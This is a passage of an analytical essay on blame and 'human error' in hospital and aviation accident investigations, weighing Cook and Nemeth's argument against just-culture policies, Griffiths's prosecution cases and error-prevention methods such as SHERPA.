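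Researchers could tell the explanations apart by varying one thing at a time. If outcome bias is the main cause, reviewers who don't know the outcome should blame staff much less. If limited time and money are the main cause, investigators should go deeper when they have more of both. Comparing countries that protect accident reports from use in court with countries that don't should show the effect of the law.

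The effect of the organisation's interests is harder to isolate. Researchers could compare accidents whose deeper causes lie with the hospital's own management with equally serious accidents whose deeper causes lie with an outsider, such as a pump manufacturer. Outcome bias and cost should affect both kinds of investigation about equally. If hospitals investigate further when the causes lie with the manufacturer, Cook and Nemeth are probably right about the defence against entanglement. If hospitals stop at the nurse's error in both cases, that would count against this part of the argument. Lea couldn't make this comparison because the recommendations in the studies couldn't be matched with individual incidents.

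The two disasters that Read and colleagues mention count somewhat against Cook and Nemeth's argument. The French investigators didn't work for Air France, and the Spanish ones didn't work for the train operator, but both concentrated on the people at the controls. A state body may have its own reasons to protect a state railway, but investigators can also stop looking for causes too early when they have nothing to protect.

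### People who deserve punishment

Another objection is that critics of blame make excuses for people who behaved badly. In the other half of Griffiths's cases, people had consciously taken unreasonable risks or ignored safety rules over a period of time. It would be odd to describe the nurse or the surgeon in two of these cases as a victim of bad design. The nurse, who worked on a dementia ward, refused to hand over to the next shift, so nobody knew that a vulnerable patient had gone missing. The patient died in a road accident, and the nurse then lied about it. The surgeon's patients died at twice the normal rate, and colleagues had repeatedly raised concerns.

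The usual compromise is a just culture, a policy that protects honest mistakes from punishment but keeps sanctions for recklessness or intent. The argument for this protection is that people hide their mistakes when they are afraid. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* describes a study by Amy Edmondson in which the hospital units with the best leadership reported more than ten times as many errors as those with the worst. Edmondson concluded that nurses in the better units were more willing to admit their errors. A manager who punished units for high error counts would therefore have punished the better-led ones.

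The forum essay *Accountability Sinks* makes a similar argument about a 1991 collision in Los Angeles, which happened after an air traffic controller cleared a jet to land on a runway where a smaller plane was waiting. The jet's pilots could hardly have seen the smaller plane, because its airline's procedure was to keep most of the lights off until it was cleared for take-off. Sacking the controller would not have changed that procedure, and threatening controllers would have encouraged cover-ups. But the essay also argues that blameless review fails where people have a huge incentive to cheat, as in government procurement, because an inquiry that looks only at the system would not hold an official who takes bribes to account.

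Cook and Nemeth can accept all this. As the Vaught case showed, explaining an accident is a different task from deciding whether someone should be punished for it. That decision depends on what the person owed to others, what they knew, and what they could reasonably have done. The nurse on the dementia ward may well have deserved to lose her job, but if a patient there can die because of one missed handover, the ward will still be dangerous when somebody else works there.

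In practice the two tasks are hard to separate. The same interviews often serve both, and a nurse who expects punishment will be careful about what she tells investigators. Someone also has to decide which mistakes were honest, and the experiment by Lea and colleagues suggests that people will be harsher if the patient died. A just culture therefore depends on the kind of judgment that critics of "human error" distrust. One remedy is to involve the people who make that judgment. Read and colleagues describe how Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, has spent fifteen years teaching prosecutors, controllers and pilots about just culture, which EU regulations now recognise.

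MacLeod, a former human factors manager at an airline, suggests in the blog post *Error isn't a problem* that if an organisation really needs a just culture policy, its leaders don't understand error. If Cook and Nemeth are right, those leaders may understand it very well. A policy is useful because it restrains managers who know that blaming a nurse would be convenient.

The forum essay's point about incentives also applies to managers. If they benefit when a report goes no further than frontline staff, they have an incentive to cheat, and a blameless review is riskiest when it covers them. Cook and Nemeth's argument therefore gives a reason to be lenient with the nurse who misread the label and stricter with anyone who cuts an investigation short.

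The surgeon's case shows that an organisation can also blame too little. If a hospital calls its own surgeon dangerous before a scandal becomes public, it invites questions about who hired him and who ignored the complaints. The same self-interest that leads managers to blame someone after an accident could lead them to protect that person beforehand.

People don't necessarily learn from an accident just because nobody is punished. Prosecutors dropped 180 of Griffiths's 192 cases, but she finds that no institution collects the lessons from them, and that hospitals often don't make the changes coroners recommend after a death. She had earlier argued for a new criminal offence of medical neglect, but now thinks it would punish more care workers without dealing with the causes. She would prefer a national body that gathers the findings and checks whether anyone acts on them. This would at least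 make it harder for hospitals to overlook recommendations, which leniency towards nurses would not do.

### Error as a working category

Some critics go further than Cook and Nemeth and say there is no such thing as human error. Reason and Hobbs, in *Varieties of Error*, dismiss this view, joking that everyone knows what an error is except the psychologists whose job is to define it. They then start from a working definition that has proved useful in real settings.

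Those who defend the term "human error" have a good case when the aim is to prevent errors rather than to explain accidents. Read and colleagues describe a method called SHERPA, in which an analyst breaks a task into steps and uses a checklist of error types to identify what could go wrong at each one. The analyst then rates the likelihood and seriousness of each error and looks for ways to prevent it. Anyone who did this for a B-17 would probably have noticed that a pilot could pull the wrong lever. Because nothing has happened yet, there is nobody to blame, and the label does not serve the purposes that Cook and Nemeth describe.

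Read and colleagues note that calling an action an error marks it as unintended, which may protect someone from an unfair accusation of breaking the rules on purpose.

Read and colleagues recommend that specialists stop treating human error as a cause of accidents and stop proposing remedies aimed at individual behaviour, but keep using methods like SHERPA in design. This seems right, and it is compatible with Cook and Nemeth, who criticise the use of the label after an accident. Read and colleagues also want investigators to replace "error" with neutral words such as "action" or "decision". That will probably achieve less, since investigators can avoid the word and still recommend retraining the nurse without mentioning who bought the vials.
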